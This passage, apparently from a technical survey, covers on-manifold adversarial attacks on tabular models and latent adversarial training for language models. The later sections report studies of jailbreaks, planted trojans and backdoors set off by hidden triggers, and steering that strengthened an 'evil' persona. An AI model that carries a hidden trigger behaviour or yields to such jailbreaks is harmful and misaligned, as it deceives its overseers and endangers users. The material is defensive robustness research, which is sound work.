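The first alteration describes someone who joined the bank three years before being born. The second describes a student who changed accounts, which is ordinary. An L2 ball of radius 0.5 includes the first record but not the second, because L2 distance doesn't reflect dependencies between columns and gives every change of category the same large size.

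The experimenter can write down the rule that nobody joins a bank before birth. But most links between columns are only tendencies (few 17-year-olds have a business account), and there may be too many to list. An autoencoder can learn some of them from the data.

### A latent attack on tables

*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) adapts latent search from images to tables. Its VAE turns each category into a short list of learned numbers, combines these with the numerical columns, and encodes the whole record as 8 or 16 numbers. The decoder returns a value for each numerical column and a probability for each possible category, and the most probable category goes into the record.

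Training minimises the squared error on the numerical columns, the cross-entropy on the categories, a weighted KL term, and the loss of a small classifier that predicts the record's label from its code. The classifier separates the classes, as in the autoencoder of Swain and colleagues, and improved reconstruction of the numerical columns on all six datasets. A GAN was much worse with categories, rebuilding 12% of them correctly on census records, compared with 99% for the VAE.

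The attacker looks for a change δ to the code that minimises

$$\lambda \max\Big(s_y(x') - \max_{i \neq y} s_i(x'),\; 0\Big) + \|\delta\|_2^2, \qquad x' = D(E(x)+\delta)$$

where s_i is the score that the model under attack gives to class i. The first term is the lead of the correct class, and it reaches zero when another class catches up. The second is a penalty on latent distance, so the attack has no fixed radius η.

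As with a penalty on reconstruction error, a single weight allows more change to some records than to others, and an attack may fail only because the penalty was too high. He and colleagues set λ to 1 in their main tests. In a sweep of settings on the census data, raising λ from 0.5 to 1 increased the success rate from 52% to 67% and the average latent distance from 0.45 to 0.85.

### In-distribution success

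To measure how many attacks succeed with realistic records, He and colleagues define the *in-distribution success rate*:

$$\text{success rate} \times (1 - \text{outlier rate})$$

A record counts as an outlier if its code is too far from the average training code, measured by the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the spread of the codes. The experiments covered three models: an ordinary neural network, a decision tree with probabilistic branches, and a transformer for tables. The table gives the in-distribution success rate against the ordinary network, with the plain success rate in brackets. DeltaZ, an earlier latent attack, multiplies each latent coordinate by a factor and works only with two classes.

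| Dataset | Records | PGD on columns | PGD on the code | DeltaZ | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 30,162 | 20.8% (95.8%) | 12.2% (59.2%) | 50.0% (73.4%) | 42.6% (51.0%) |
| Phishing (websites) | 11,430 | 0.0% (96.8%) | 21.0% (93.0%) | 79.6% (82.6%) | 80.6% (98.0%) |
| German credit (loans) | 1,000 | 70.4% (89.5%) | 16.8% (18.1%) | 8.1% (8.1%) | 9.4% (9.4%) |
| Electricity (prices) | 45,312 | 62.6% (62.6%) | 66.4% (73.2%) | 64.6% (65.8%) | 77.8% (80.2%) |
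| PenDigits (pen strokes) | 10,992 | 85.0% (85.4%) | 61.8% (66.0%) | – | 85.8% (90.8%) |
| Covertype (forests) | 581,012 | 0.0% (95.0%) | 45.7% (85.1%) | – | 56.7% (88.7%) |

Across all three models, the new attack had the highest in-distribution success rate in 11 of 18 cases. Its advantage over PGD on the columns was largest on Phishing and Covertype, where the test rejected every PGD record made against the ordinary network. On Electricity and PenDigits, the test rejected almost no PGD records, although PGD could change each scaled column by up to 0.5. Those two datasets are almost entirely numerical, which suggests that changes to categorical columns cause many of the rejections on the other datasets.

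PGD on the latent code also often produced outliers, and on Adult 79% of its records were outliers. PGD can move every latent coordinate by the same amount, but some coordinates may hardly vary in the training data, so a step of 0.5 in one of them could be many standard deviations. The penalty on ‖δ‖² discourages movement in coordinates that do not help the attack.

On German credit, the new attack succeeded only 9% to 13% of the time against each of the three models. He et al. attribute this to the small dataset. With 1,000 records, the VAE rebuilt only 74% of the categories correctly, so reconstruction alone changed an average of nearly three of a record's 11 categorical columns. On PenDigits, the attack did worse against the decision tree than both kinds of PGD did.

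Attackers may also want to change few columns, but a latent attack gives them little control over how many change. On Adult, the attack changed 4.7 of the 12 columns on average. Penalizing the total size of the column changes lowered that average only to 4.6, while the success rate fell from 51% to 29%. Each latent coordinate can affect several columns, so the attacker cannot simply keep a chosen column unchanged.

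### Whether the outlier test is independent

The outlier test uses the same VAE as the attack. For a latent attack, the published formula measures the attacker's chosen code, E(x) + δ, rather than the decoded record. The attack penalises the size of δ, so it tends to produce codes that pass the test. If the decoder turned such a code into a record of a customer who joined before being born, the test would not detect the error.

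The German credit results show this weakness. The test found no outliers among the records that the new attack produced against the ordinary network, even though the VAE gets a quarter of the categories wrong without an attack. Hand-written rules, or a model of the data that the attacker did not use, would be a better check.

As printed, the formula also compares the distance with a limit meant for the squared distance. With 16 latent coordinates, the limit should be about 5.1, but the printed one is 26.3. If the program follows the printed formula, it misses all but the most distant outliers.

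Multiplying the two rates also assumes that successful and failed attacks are equally likely to be outliers. On Adult, with 51% success and 16.5% outliers, the true share of attacks that succeed without being outliers could be from 34.5% to 51%. Counting those attacks directly would avoid the assumption.

### Attacks on a language model's activations

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which each layer uses and adds to. These numbers are *activations*, values a network computes on the way to its answer. *Latent adversarial training* trains a model while an attacker changes its activations instead of its input text. The attacker uses the model's own latent space, so the method needs no autoencoder.

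Adam Jermyn described the idea in his 2022 post *Latent Adversarial Training*. A model might behave well until it reads the solution to a very hard cryptographic problem. A tester who cannot solve the problem will never find the input that triggers the bad behaviour. But some activation inside the model has to register that the solution has appeared, and an attacker with access to the activations can change that activation directly.

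Without limits, this attacker always wins, because it can force the model to output any word by changing the last layer. Jermyn therefore proposed three restrictions: the attacker may not touch the last few layers, may change at most about 10% of the activations in a layer, and may change each one only by a bounded amount. The last two limit the L0 and L∞ norms of the change.

A commenter pointed out that the cap on single changes could defeat the purpose. If the bad behaviour requires one activation to become very large, the attacker has to raise it through many small changes to earlier activations, which might be as hard as solving the cryptographic problem. The commenter suggested limiting the total L1 or L2 norm of the changes instead, which would allow one large change or many small ones.

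### Untargeted and targeted training

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested the method with an L_p limit. Write f₁ for the layers before the attack and f₂ for the layers after it. The training problem is

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f_2(f_1(x)+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Casper and colleagues use projected gradient descent (PGD) to find the perturbation δ, and they clip the altered activations to the range of the unaltered ones in the same batch. They aim to protect a model against failures that its developers have not foreseen, and they do not expect real attackers to have access to the activations.

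They planted *trojans*, hidden behaviours set off by a trigger, in three kinds of model, and then trained the models further on clean data. For each method, they measured the area under the curve of its best trade-offs between ordinary and robust accuracy. On ImageNet, latent training improved this area by 68% more than training with pixel attacks did, both for unfamiliar attacks and for trojans triggered by a pasted patch. For trojans triggered by a natural feature, the difference was only 1.5%. On a text classifier, they compared latent training with training that attacked the input embeddings (the numbers that represent each token), and the differences were about 1%.

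In Llama-2-7B-chat, a language model, latent training worked better against trojans than training with embedding attacks on one dataset and worse on another. Some settings of either method made a trojan harder to remove. Casper and colleagues found that latent training takes more tuning than ordinary adversarial training, and that the size of the perturbation is hard to interpret.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses targeted attacks. It pairs each harmful request with a harmful answer and a refusal. The attacker changes only the activations for the prompt, to make the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely. The developer trains the model to do the reverse under the same changes. The attacker usually changes activations at four layers at once, with a separate L2 limit for each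 layer.

They tested this on three problems:

- **Jailbreaks**, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. When the attacker wrote the start of the answer, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers 48.8% of the time. Refusal training lowered this to 13.5%, and adding attacks on both embeddings and activations lowered it to 6.8%. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.
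- **Backdoors**, another name for trojans. In one of five models, the average score for harmlessness in the presence of the trigger was −6.95. It rose to −1.27 with ordinary training on preferred and rejected answers, and to 2.78 with latent attacks as well. The developer did not need to know the trigger.
- **Unlearning**, or removing knowledge from a model. Latent attacks made this more thorough but did not make it permanent. After repeated retraining on just two examples, models recovered 60% of the lost performance on average, compared with 75% without latent attacks.

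The jailbreak figures do not show how much the latent attacks contributed, because the training also used embedding attacks. On Llama-2-7B-chat, training with embedding attacks but no latent attacks cut the success rate of the same jailbreak from 27.7% to 4.3%.

*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that these methods are too narrow because each training step uses a single change to the activations, which brings out at most one main kind of harmful behaviour. It instead searches for several different changes at once.

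### Activations that no text produces

A norm ball around a text's activations contains points that no text would produce. One reason is that the ball is continuous, while there are only finitely many texts of a given length. More importantly, real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a random change mostly leads away from the region where real activations lie, as random noise does with an image.

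Casper and colleagues regard these unreachable points as useful because an attacker who can use them may expose a failure without finding the text that triggers it. But a developer may then train the model to resist changes that could never occur.

The ball may also contain activations that resemble those of a different text. In the untargeted version, the developer trains the model to give the original text's answer, which may now be wrong, just as the label "3" is wrong for an image that has become a 5. This is less of a problem in the targeted version, because the harmful answer is unwanted whatever the prompt. But refusing may be a mistake if the activations represent a harmless request. In practice, the Llama-3-8B model that Sheshadri and colleagues trained still answered 99.8% of harmless requests.

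Scaling the ball to the activations might help. Casper and colleagues multiplied each neuron's change by that neuron's standard deviation within the batch, but found no clear difference in the results. This scaling treats neurons separately, so it cannot account for neurons that vary together. Similarly, dividing the bank's columns by their standard deviations did not exclude the impossible customer.

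Suppose two neurons each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.98. Dividing each neuron by its standard deviation changes nothing, because each standard deviation is already 1. But a step of length 1 that raises both neurons equally is about 0.7 standard deviations in that direction, while a step of the same length that raises one and lowers the other by the same amount is about 7 standard deviations.

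Sheshadri and colleagues, who call the plain ball "arguably unnatural", corrected for this in one experiment on unlearning the Harry Potter books. They used principal component analysis to find the directions in which activations vary, rescaled them to equal spread, and applied the L2 limit there. In the original activation space, this limit is an ellipsoid that is longest in the directions where real activations vary most. Unlearning was weaker than with the plain ball, but latent attacks raised the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.8 points over the same training without them. With the plain ball, they lowered it by 1.7 points. The experiment also changed which of the model's weights were trained, so the difference may not be due to the ellipsoid alone.

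Some later implementations use a plain ball with a fixed radius. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses an L2 limit of 6.0 on the embeddings and at three deeper layers. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses 2.0 at four depths in three language models. The size of typical activations can differ between layers and models, so the same radius can be a relatively larger change in some places than in others.

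*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) constrains its attacker without using a norm ball. The attacker changes the weights of the model's early layers and must leave the model's behaviour on harmless prompts intact. The same altered weights must work for many prompts, so the attacker cannot choose a separate change for each.

### Learned models of activations

Several 2026 studies concern *steering*, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations to change what it writes. Steering too strongly makes the text incoherent. *Why Steering Works* (2026) explains this by assuming that real activations lie near a manifold, and that the later layers become less reliable as steering moves the activations away from it. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), steering along a curve fitted to real activations kept a model's predictions much closer to the intended ones than steering in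 a straight line.

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained a diffusion model on a billion activations from the middle layer of a language model. To correct a steered activation, they added noise and then removed it with the diffusion model, as SDEdit does for images. At the same steering strength, the corrected activations produced more fluent text, as judged by a language model. The method also strengthened unwanted personas, including an "evil" one, at the same level of fluency. Harmful behaviour can therefore survive a correction towards realistic activations, so restricting an attacker to realistic activations may not prevent it.

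Sparse autoencoders are a more common way to model activations. Their codes are usually longer than the activation, but a penalty or a fixed limit keeps almost all the numbers in a code at zero. Researchers hope that each remaining number stands for a recognisable concept. Luo and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders approximate real activations less well than their diffusion model. For a Llama model with a billion parameters, the Fréchet distance from real activations was 1.99 for the sparse autoencoder's reconstructions and 0.53 for activations that the diffusion model generated from noise. The distance between two samples of real activations was 0.22. A cap on a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error would have to be loose enough to admit real activations that the autoencoder reconstructs badly.

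Researchers have used sparse autoencoders in both attacks and defences. *Layer-Wise Perturbations via Sparse Autoencoders for Adversarial Text Generation* (2025) uses their features to choose changes to a model's activations. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies how inserting a sparse autoencoder into a language model affects attacks on the model. No published work appears to use a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error, or a generative model of activations, as the budget for latent adversarial training.

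Luo and colleagues' diffusion model could supply such a budget, but it would still need a closeness constraint. Because it models each token's activations separately, an attacker could make every token's activations realistic even though no text could produce the whole sequence. Similarly, a bank record could list a customer's age as 17 and their time with the bank as 20 years, which are both ordinary values but can't both be true of the same person.
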